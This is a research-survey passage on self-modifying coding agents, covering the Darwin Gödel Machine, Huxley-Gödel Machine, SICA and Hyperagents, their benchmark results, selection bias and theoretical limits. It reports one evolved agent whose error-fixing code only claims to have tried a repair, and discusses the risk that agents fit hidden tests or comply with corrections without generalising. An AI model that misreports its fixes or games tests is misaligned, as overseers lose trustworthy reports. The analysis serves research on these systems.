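Coding agents that rewrote their own code solved far more benchmark tasks than their starting versions did. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) raised its score on a set of programming tasks from 20.0% to 50.0%, about the level of a hand-designed agent using the same language model. The size of such gains depends partly on how simple the starting agent was, and partly on researchers choosing the best agent by its score on the same tasks they report.

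The self-modifying learners of earlier decades had to search among low-level instructions or network weights. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that this held those learners back, and that foundation models (large pretrained models) make the search much smaller because they can propose sensible changes in ordinary language and code. Such an agent consists of a foundation model and a scaffold, the code around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and control flow. The agents in this section change only the scaffold, leaving the model and what it learned in training unchanged.

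Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, also gave up the Gödel machine's requirement for proof. They argue that most changes to an AI system can't be proved helpful in practice. For example, a new testing tool might seem useful but confuse an agent that works with a different setup. Their system, the DGM, therefore makes a change and then tests the new agent on programming tasks.

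This rule is much looser than the Statistical Gödel Machine's, which limits the chance of ever accepting a harmful change. The DGM sets no such limit and keeps a new agent even if it scores worse than its parent, as long as it can still edit code. The score only affects how often the DGM builds on that agent later.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The main run began with one simple agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran shell commands, and the other viewed and edited files but could only show or overwrite a whole file at a time. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from software projects on GitHub. The agent receives a project's code and a description of the issue, and hidden tests determine whether its change solves the problem.

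Each cycle has six steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive, the stored tree of all working agents so far.
2. Give OpenAI's o1 model the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, along with its attempted solution, the hidden tests and their results.
3. Have o1 choose one general improvement and describe it as if it were a GitHub issue about the agent's own code.
4. Let the parent solve that issue by editing its own code, which produces a child.
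5. Test the child on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on another 50. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two, test it on 140 more.
6. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, discard it.

The first step favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent $i$ that solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ children that can edit code gets the weight

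$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

and the DGM picks parents at random in proportion to these weights. Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, while another solves 40% and has none. Their weights are 0.10 and about 0.27, so the DGM is more likely to pick the weaker agent. A third agent that solves only 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.05. It will rarely become a parent, but it always has a chance.

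An agent can rewrite any of its own code, but it can't change the rule for picking parents, the archive, the tests or the prompts for o1. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could have replaced the equivalent parts of itself. In the main run, 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code.

### The scores and how well they transferred

After 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks. Claude still edited the agents in this run, but OpenAI's smaller o3-mini solved the exercises. Zhang and colleagues then tested the first agent and the best one on all of Polyglot, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%.

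For comparison, OpenHands, a hand-designed open-source agent, had solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks in existing results with the same version of Claude. On Polyglot, the best agent did far better than Aider, a popular hand-designed agent.

They also tested whether the improvements would carry over to other models and tasks:

| Agent evolved on | Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
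| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that evolved there, even though it had evolved without any of those exercises. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent, but it solved three times as many tasks in the evolved agent. The crude starting tools were probably holding both models back.

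The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well to other models. With o3-mini, it gained 16.5 percentage points on the full benchmark, but with either version of Claude it gained little more than one. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. It seems more likely that many of them made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that Claude did not share. The improvements transferred better between programming languages. An agent that evolved only on Polyglot's Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on all of them.

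The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, much of it for testing. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, compared with $5 for 60 Polyglot exercises with o3-mini.

### Better tools and more attempts

The edits that raised the score were practical and fairly ordinary. One let the agent view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. Another let it replace specific text without rewriting the whole file. Later edits had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best one. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which took part in the work, also lists a record of earlier attempts and why they failed, and a step that checks proposed changes.

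Finer file editing removed a handicap that the designers had deliberately left in the starting agent to make improvement easy to see. Making several attempts per task can raise the score even if the agent is no better at any single attempt. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, at least one of three succeeds about 66% of the time, though the agent must then recognise which one.

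Extra attempts also cost more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents were more expensive to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. The main comparison doesn't hold spending per task constant, so it can't show how much of the gain came from using the model more often.

The same idea could succeed or fail depending on its implementation. Several agents tried to add finer file editing, and their versions performed very differently. The archive may help here, because the DGM can return to an earlier agent and try the idea again.

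### What the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the archive, so the DGM always continued from the latest agent that could still edit code. It reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench and stayed at 14.0% on Polyglot.

This comparison may overstate the archive's importance. Without the archive, the DGM had to build on a bad edit whenever the agent still worked, and could never return to an earlier version. Most engineers would at least go back to the best version so far. A further test did this by keeping the archive but always picking the highest-scoring agent to modify. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the full DGM. A run in which the starting agent made all the edits scored close to the highest-score test, with 39.0% and 28.0%.

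Being able to return to a good version therefore seems to account for about 17 points of the 27-point benefit on SWE-bench, more than branching from weaker agents does. The remaining 10 points are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' explanation that weaker agents can lead to better ones later. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A search that always picked the highest scorer would probably have abandoned both.

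But these figures appear to come from a single SWE-bench run of each version, and an early lucky edit could change the rest of a run. The versions also ran for the same number of iterations, but the full DGM cost more than twice as much as the run without an archive, which cost about $10,000. On Polyglot, three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there seems repeatable.

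### Earlier and narrower self-rewriting

The DGM was not the first system to have a language model edit the code that calls it. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program they call an improver. It takes a solution to some task, asks a model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code as the solution to improve:

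$$I_t=I_{t-1}(\hat u,\,I_{t-1},\,L).$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds, $L$ is the language model and $\hat u$ is an improver's average score on a set of ordinary tasks. STOP can edit only the improver; the model, tasks and scoring are fixed.

The main task was to work out a hidden rule from strings of 10 bits, some of which had wrong labels. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use established search methods such as beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the scores fell as the rounds went on, so self-rewriting can make a program worse if the model is too weak.

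Zelikman and colleagues also tried one of the better improvers on five new tasks without further changes, and it beat the original on all of them. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. They tested only one improver this way and picked it for its good performance, so a typical one might transfer less well.

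*Gödel Agent* (2024) describes an agent that can change its own logic while it runs. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) write in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that it does this with special tools that modify small parts of the agent, and that it was tested on reading, mathematics and science questions instead of software tasks. *Gödel Agent* presents its experiments as a demonstration that the approach is feasible. It also raises, but does not test, the possibility that an agent could make its own code too complicated for it to understand and improve.

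### SICA and the effect of time limits

Robeyns and colleagues built the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which can edit all of its own Python code. It resembles the version of the DGM that always picks the best agent. In each round, the best agent so far studies the archive, chooses an improvement and makes it. Its rating of an agent combines performance, cost and speed:

$$U=0.5\,p+0.25\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{c}{\$10}\big)\Big)+0.25\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{t}{300\text{ s}}\big)\Big),$$

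where $p$ is the benchmark score, $c$ the cost per problem and $t$ the time. If the agent runs out of time, the rating is halved. Speed and cost matter a great deal in this formula. An agent that solved every problem but used almost all the allowed time and money would get about 0.5, the same as one that gave up immediately at no cost.

SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% in one run of 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. Progress was uneven, and the score jumped from 27% in round 13 to 53% in round 14. SICA's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, rose from 65% to 71%. The experiment compared SICA only with the agent it started from.

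That baseline was probably too low. Robeyns and colleagues point out that the five-minute limit on each problem may have reduced SICA's starting score, and that much of the early improvement came from editing files faster and more cheaply.

In a second experiment, SICA had little success on mathematics and science questions. Its starting version averaged 76% on two such tests, while o3-mini, the model it called for reasoning, scored 87% and 79% on its own. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that extra instructions about how to reason interrupted a model that already reasoned well. Changes to a scaffold seem to help most when the model needs tools and organisation to finish a long task.

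### Agents that share their experience

In the DGM, a useful edit in one branch of the archive can't reach an agent in another branch. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by picking two parents at a time and showing each the other's past edits, failed attempts and logs. Each parent then edits its own code. The selection rule multiplies an agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the tasks it solves differ from those that similar agents solve.

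Weng and colleagues report that their system improved from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Their own version of the DGM reached 56.7% with the same number of agents. OpenHands with GPT-5, the best comparable hand-designed agent, had scored 71.8%. They identified nine tools behind the improvements. Their best agent combined eight of them, while the DGM's best agent had five and the other four were left in separate branches, which is direct evidence of the problem that sharing is meant to solve.

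The headline scores are harder to interpret because Weng and colleagues, to save money, used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two-thirds of the run and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. The rise to 71.0% probably came partly from the better model. The DGM used the same schedule, so the change of model doesn't make the comparison between the two systems unfair.

However, the two systems' scores may come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 tasks, but no whole number out of the benchmark's 500. A score of 71.0% matches 355 out of 500, but no whole number out of 60. If the group-evolving agent was tested on the full benchmark and the DGM on only 60 tasks, the true gap could be larger or smaller than 14.3 points.

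The table compares the systems' main results:

| System | What it can edit | Result | Main comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STOP | The program that improves solutions | 3-SAT: 21.2% to 75.1% | Original improver |
| SICA | The agent's own code | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks: 17% to 53% | Starting agent |
| DGM | The agent's own code | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks: 20.0% to 50.0% | OpenHands with the same model: 51.0% |
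| Group-Evolving Agents | Each agent's own code, using shared experience | SWE-bench Verified: 20.0% to 71.0% | DGM: 56.7%; OpenHands with GPT-5: 71.8% |

The last three systems all started at 20% or below. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) also lists Live-SWE-agent, which creates new tools while it works on a task and improved from 70.6% to 75.4%. The systems used different models and methods, but the contrast suggests that large gains are easier to get from a weak scaffold. None of these results shows an agent improving far beyond what people had already built with comparable models.

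### Picking a winner and reporting its score

When researchers test many agents and report the best score, that score tends to be higher than the agent's true success rate. Suppose 40 agents each have a 30% chance of solving any task, and each tries 50 tasks. The best score will average about 44% by luck alone. On new tasks, the winner would score about 30%.

The DGM's Polyglot results probably include some of this effect. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that helped select it but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so the gain shrank from 24 points on those 50 tasks to 16.5 on the full benchmark. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but 16.5 points is the better estimate of its size.

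Zhang and colleagues did not report a similar check on all of SWE-bench Verified. The 140 extra tasks made the top agents' scores more reliable, but results on those tasks also helped determine which agent was best. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain a rise from 20.0% to 50.0%, because with 200 tasks the margin of error on a score of 50% is about 7 points either way.

The tasks also lacked variety, since all 200 came from three Python projects. Zhang and colleagues list 153 from Django (a framework for building websites), 25 from Sphinx (a tool for writing documentation) and 22 from Astropy (a library for astronomers). An agent that did well on this set might have learned habits that suit Django more than programming in general, though its success on Polyglot shows that at least some of the gain was broader.

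The benchmark could also have influenced the agents through the o1 model, which saw the hidden tests when it proposed improvements and so could have suggested features that helped agents pass those tests in particular. Zhang and colleagues instructed the model to propose general improvements, and they found no sign of memorised answers when they read the logs and edits. Others can check this, because the team's public code repository, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, links to the models' output from the experiments.

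### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

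Faulty tests affect a comparison between two scaffolds less than they affect each scaffold's score, because both are run on the same tests. But they make scores near the top hard to interpret, since an agent may have to guess what a faulty test requires.

A subtler problem is that the model may have been trained on the benchmark problems. The DGM's model was frozen, so it can't have memorised more answers during the run, but the starting agent may have failed to use answers the model had already memorised. If the model had learned a fix in training but the agent made mistakes when it rewrote a long file, a better editing tool would raise the score without making the agent better at unfamiliar problems. Zhang and colleagues thought SWE-bench was probably in the training data of such models, and chose Polyglot partly because it was less likely to be. The doubling of the score on Polyglot, from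 14.2% to 28.9%, is therefore better evidence of a general gain than the SWE-bench result.

### What happened when others ran it

Weng and colleagues' run of the DGM was one outside test, and it also produced a large gain. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) provide another in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. They ran the DGM on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer software tasks, and then tested the resulting agents on two other benchmarks without further changes. They ran it three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and once with Qwen-3.7-Plus:

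| Model | Benchmark | Starting agent | After the DGM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | SWE-bench Pro (used during the run) | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek | Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen | SWE-bench Pro (used during the run) | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen | SWE-bench Verified | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen | Polyglot | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The DGM again produced a large improvement on the tasks it used for selection. The three DeepSeek runs ended at 85.0%, 86.7% and 88.3%, so this result did not depend on one lucky run. Each run cost about $45 and took about 43 hours, much less than the original. But with DeepSeek, none of the improvement carried over to the other benchmarks, and with Qwen only a little did. This conflicts with the original SWE-bench run, whose best agent doubled its score on Polyglot. One possible reason is that newer models already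 did well with the simple starting tools, which left fewer general handicaps to remove.

Both outside tests come from researchers promoting rival methods, who had less reason to get the best out of the DGM. Ren and colleagues' method, ELITE, improves agents without testing them on programming tasks. In each round, it makes seven separate edits to the same parent, has the model compare the code, and combines the edits that seem to work well together. The only automatic checks are that the new agent runs and follows basic rules. With DeepSeek, ELITE raised the score on SWE-bench Pro to 85.6%, almost as high as the DGM's, and reached 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot.

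This result challenges the idea that benchmark tests can replace proof, because a capable model picked useful edits by reading code. Some checking was still necessary. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, the average score on SWE-bench Pro fell to 59.4%, slightly below where it had started.

They also tried a version of ELITE that kept the seven edits but chose the child with the highest score on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. The score rose from 85.6% to 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, but fell from 73.3% to 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 69.3% to 62.0% on Polyglot. They ran this version only once, so the differences are uncertain, but one would expect them if selecting agents by their scores on a benchmark partly fits the agents to that benchmark.

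## Did rewriting themselves make agents better at rewriting themselves?

In some experiments, agents that rewrote themselves became better at rewriting themselves, but nobody has shown that such gains build on one another. The clearest evidence comes from Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own editing procedure. The procedure it learned on two kinds of task also produced better agents for a third. But when the system could keep improving, starting with that procedure made no significant difference to its final score.

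A higher benchmark score shows only that an agent has become better at its tasks. To test whether it has also become better at making improvements, researchers can have the old and new versions each edit a copy of the same agent, then compare the results. Even if the new version does better, its improvements may not compound. If a better tool lets an editor raise an agent's score by 4 points per round instead of 2, and the rate then stays at 4, the editor has improved once. Compounding would mean that the faster editor also finds its next improvement sooner, so the rate keeps rising.

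### Keeping the editor fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) assumes that agents that program better also make better edits, since changing an agent's code is itself a programming task. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version in which the starting agent, rather than the improved agents, made every edit. The system still built an archive and chose parents from it.

This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. Using only the starting agent's edits, it gained 19 points on SWE-bench Verified and 14 on Polyglot, while the full DGM gained 30 and 24. The differences of 11 points on SWE-bench Verified and 10 on Polyglot are an estimate of what the DGM gained by letting improved agents do the editing.

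The comparison tests only the effect of which agent carries out an edit, not which one decides what to change, because a fixed prompt to another model produced the proposals in both versions. The benefit may also have come from a single early step. The starting agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so any descendant with a tool for editing part of a file had an advantage in every later edit. That would make agents better at rewriting themselves, but it could happen only once. The SWE-bench figures appear to come from one run of each version, so the 11-point difference is uncertain.

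### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, questioned whether an agent's benchmark score is a good guide to its descendants' performance. They call an agent's capacity to produce good descendants its metaproductivity. Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), estimates each agent's metaproductivity and uses the estimates to decide which agent to edit next.

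If the search can identify the best agent at the end of a run, the clade-metaproductivity of an agent $a$ is

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\Big].$$

Here $C(a)$ is the clade of $a$ at the end of the run, meaning $a$ and all its descendants, and $U$ is an agent's true success rate. The expectation averages over the ways the rest of the run could go. Wang and colleagues also define a global version, which counts the best agent anywhere in the final tree, because edits in one lineage can provide useful information to another. They use the narrower version because the global one is hard to estimate.

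HGM estimates CMP by pooling test results:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed by }a\text{ and its descendants so far}}{\text{tests taken by }a\text{ and its descendants so far}}.$$

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, and its two children pass 10 of 60 each. The estimate for A is 50/180, or 0.28. Agent B passes 24 of 60, but its children pass 30 and 33, so its estimate is 87/180, or 0.48. A search guided by each agent's own score would favour A, while HGM strongly favours B.

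To choose which agent to edit, HGM draws a random number for each one from a distribution around its estimate and takes the highest draw. The distribution is wider for lineages with fewer tests. HGM also assigns tests one at a time instead of giving every new agent a fixed batch. The target is about $N^{0.6}$ agents after $N$ tests, or 55 agents after 800 tests. At 60 tests per agent, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

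The estimate takes an average, whereas the definition takes a maximum. In the example, the best agent in A's lineage scores 0.50 and the best in B's scores 0.55, so most of the gap between the two estimates comes from A's low-scoring children. HGM reduces this effect by testing agents that do well more often, which increases their weight in the average. For an agent with no children, the estimate is its own score.

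Metaproductivity also doesn't directly measure improvement. Suppose one agent and its two children all score 50%, while another agent scores 20% and its two children each score 40%. If all are tested equally often, the first lineage has the higher estimate, 0.50 against 0.33, even though only the second agent produced children that score higher than it does.

### How the theorem connects HGM to the Gödel machine

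Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the exact value of CMP could do what a Gödel machine does, under four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score counts. Schmidhuber's original machine collects rewards throughout its life.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on the time or on earlier events. The original machine has one life and cannot reset its environment.
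- Proofs are free. The original machine has to justify the time it spends searching for them.
- Each edit costs exactly one unit of a known budget, and nothing else uses up the budget.

They also assume that the machine knows its utility function completely. At each step, the machine either keeps the current agent or replaces it with its newest child. The agent it picks produces the next child, and the machine can't return to agents it has left behind. The final agent must therefore come from the picked agent's lineage, so that agent's CMP is the expected final score from picking it. Choosing the agent with the higher CMP every time is therefore optimal, and comparing the two values can replace a proof.

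The theorem is of limited use because a system that already knows how well each choice will turn out can obviously choose well. The difficulty is in finding those values, and the theorem doesn't show that a pooled pass rate comes close to them. The experiments also departed from its assumptions by limiting the number of tests instead of the number of edits, and by letting HGM return to any agent in the tree.

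### How well scores predicted good descendants

Wang and colleagues compared HGM with the DGM and with SICA, the coding agent that always edits its best version so far. All three began with the same agent, which scored 40% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 20.3% on Polyglot. Each system was limited to 800 tests.

The table shows how well each system's guide for choosing agents correlated with the best score among an agent's descendants, as calculated after the runs. SICA and the DGM used the agent's own score as the guide, and HGM used its pooled estimate. The correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests.

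| | SICA | DGM | HGM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation, SWE-bench | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| Correlation, Polyglot | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
| Final score, SWE-bench | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Final score, Polyglot | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| CPU-hours, SWE-bench | Did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
| CPU-hours, Polyglot | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicted its best descendant's score. The correlations of 0.285 and 0.444 account for about 8% and 20% of the variation, respectively. This weakens the DGM's assumption that agents that program better have better descendants. One possible reason is that, in these runs, a large model made the edits while a smaller one took the tests, so a scaffold that helped the small model may have done little for the large one.

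HGM's advantage is harder to judge. When every estimate counts equally, its correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444. HGM's estimate also uses results from an agent's descendants, which didn't exist when the agent was new. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant. The remaining correlation shows that different branches of a family tend to perform alike. That helps a search, but it doesn't show that HGM can recognise a promising agent in advance. The target is also noisy, because having more descendants gives an agent more chances of a lucky high score.

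HGM had the highest final score on both benchmarks, but by a small margin. On SWE-bench it solved 34 of the 60 tasks and the DGM solved 32. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with HGM solving 18 of 59 tasks and the DGM solving 16. Wang and colleagues give one score per system and no measure of variation between runs. SICA stopped after 360 tests on SWE-bench because its prompts had become too long for the model.

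The savings in computing time are larger. The DGM used 2.4 times as much on SWE-bench and nearly 7 times as much on Polyglot. Much of the difference may come from running edits and tests in parallel whenever a processor was free, which has little to do with metaproductivity.

In a longer run with 8,000 tests, HGM improved a stronger starting agent from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. On 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that the run had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading hand-designed agent, scored 39.6% with the same model. The improvement carried over to new tasks, but task scores don't measure whether the final agent was better at rewriting itself.

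Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that learned to make several self-modifications in one step, which they see as a form of unprompted meta-improvement. But when the error-fixing function in the code they print finds a syntax error or a missing module, it only records a message about the repair it "would attempt", then reports that it has tried to resolve the problem.

### Making the editor editable

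The DGM uses a fixed prompt, written for programming tasks, to decide what each agent should change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed that step in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent's initial instruction is only to modify any part of the code. The meta agent can also see earlier test results and how many rounds remain.

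They built this into the DGM's archive search and ran each version five times. On Polyglot, the median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a similar gain to the original DGM's. They also trained hyperagents on two other kinds of task together:

- In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it.
- In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, which a standard learning algorithm then uses to train a simulated four-legged robot. Agents practised on walking forward, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

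The table gives median scores on the test tasks after 100 rounds.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM with a prompt rewritten for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

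Hyperagents did significantly better than every other version except the DGM with the rewritten prompt, where the difference could be due to chance. Making the meta agent editable therefore worked about as well as having a person adapt the prompt by hand.

The zeros in paper review are misleading. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. An agent that accepted 99% of papers scored 49%, so an agent could get about half marks without judging the papers. The gain is about 22 points over that level, compared with 71 over zero.

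The fixed meta agent was also a very weak editor, failing in most runs to correct the format in 100 rounds. As with the coding agents' task scores, a poor starting point made a large improvement easier. Editing still improved, since the editable version began with the same meta agent and corrected the format.

The meta agents added several tools that nobody had asked for, including a record of scores across generations and a memory file with notes on why earlier changes had failed. In one note, a meta agent warned that a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers. Another tool checked for this kind of bias automatically.

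### Moving the editor to a new kind of task

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had learned something general. They took one hyperagent from each of the five runs and gave it a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They chose the agents whose descendants had improved most over the agent's own score within a few generations. Unlike HGM's estimate, this measure subtracts the agent's own score.

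The meta agent could produce up to 50 new task agents but could not edit itself during the test. The result, called imp@50, is the gain in test score from the first task agent to the best new one. To find out which part of the hyperagent mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed all the learned edits to one part and kept those to the other:

| Part moved to the new task | Gain in each of the five runs | Median |
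| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is the best available evidence that self-modification can improve an agent's ability to modify agents. The runs with only the learned meta agent began with the same task agent as the runs with neither learned part, so the difference must come from the meta agent. All five learned meta agents produced a gain of at least 0.55, while the original never produced more than 0.13. Meta agents from the DGM with the rewritten prompt had a median gain of zero on the same test, so what they had learned did not transfer.

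The size of this gain also calls for caution. The first task agent again scored 0 because its output was in the wrong format, so an editor that had learned to read error reports could raise the score a lot just by fixing the format. Zhang and colleagues also count rounds rather than computation, so some of a learned meta agent's advantage may come from making more model calls per round, which it could do within a time limit.

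### Did the gains compound?

To test directly whether the improvements compound, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents edit themselves for 200 rounds on mathematics grading. Runs that began with the learned hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640, and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The runs with learned hyperagents improved faster early on, but the others had nearly caught up by the end.

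If improvement compounded strongly, the early lead should have grown. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With five pairs of runs, the exact form of the statistical test can reach significance only if every pair favours the same version. Both versions may also have been approaching the limit of what the underlying model could do on this task.

A strong starting point again left less room for improvement. In another run, a learned meta agent spent 200 rounds improving ProofAutoGrader, an existing hand-designed grader. The grader's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

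Several parts of the system stayed fixed throughout, including the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the number of rounds. The rule for picking parents was also fixed in the main experiments. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite that rule, starting from random choice. The agents reinvented well-known methods for balancing promising options against untried ones. The average score over paper review and robot design was 0.491 with the rewritten rule, 0.428 with random choice and 0.532 with the hand-designed rule, but none of these differences was significant.

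Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, which Zhang and colleagues think may be due to the fixed tasks and scoring. They describe the gains as "compounding across runs" in their conclusion, but the evidence better fits the more careful statement in their introduction that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### Can self-modification destroy the ability to learn?

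*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), by Wang, Dorchen and Jin, gives a theoretical reason why self-improvement might undermine itself. They consider an agent that makes any edit it can prove will immediately raise its utility. Such an edit may improve the agent's results on existing evidence while weakening its ability to learn from new evidence.

The argument depends on capacity, the range of patterns that a family of models can fit. Capacity is often measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models in the family can label in every possible way. In standard learning theory, the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones is at most roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $n$ is the number of examples. With $d=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the gap is at most about 0.1. If edits raise $d$ to 10,000,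 the bound becomes useless because it rises to 1, the largest gap possible.

An agent could rewrite itself by adding a stored answer for every problem it fails. Each addition would raise its score on known problems, but that score would not indicate how well it handles new ones. According to the paper, learning guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of data survive only if one fixed capacity limit covers all the models the agent's edits could reach.

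Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is partly protected against edits that ruin later learning, because its target theorem covers all future utility, not just the immediate gain. It would reject such an edit if its axioms let it predict the damage. The coding agents lack this protection, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them either, because they can write any Python program and so nothing limits the capacity of the agents they might become.

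The experiments are consistent with this theory but do not test it closely. In Ren and colleagues' DeepSeek runs of the DGM, the gains did not carry over to other benchmarks, as can happen under the theory. But the original DGM doubled its score on a benchmark it had not used, and the longer HGM run gained 5.3 points on unseen tasks. These gains are compatible with the theory because an agent that loses its guarantee for every possible distribution can still succeed on the tasks it meets. A closer test would limit the size of the agents' code in some runs and compare how well the gains transferred.

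*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to human correction. Human feedback is also a limited set of examples, so an agent whose capacity grows without limit might comply with each correction without generalising from it. None of the self-rewriting experiments described here measured whether agents generalised from corrections.

### Does self-improvement require introspection?

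In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that lasting self-improvement requires introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operations and choose changes on that basis. They take the idea of a complexity threshold from John von Neumann, who argued in the 1940s that a machine below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself.

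Their formal argument uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain and use a complete description of itself. They construct programs that simulate and rewrite their own code, and claim to prove that these programs are equivalent to Gödel machines in the rewrites they make. If so, Schmidhuber's optimality theorem and its limits would also apply to these programs. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement.

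The equivalence covers these constructed programs, not existing language models, which the paper describes as having only "quasi-introspection". A coding agent can read all of its scaffold but cannot inspect or change the model that does most of its reasoning. The equivalence therefore doesn't imply that the DGM or Hyperagents has the guarantees of a Gödel machine.

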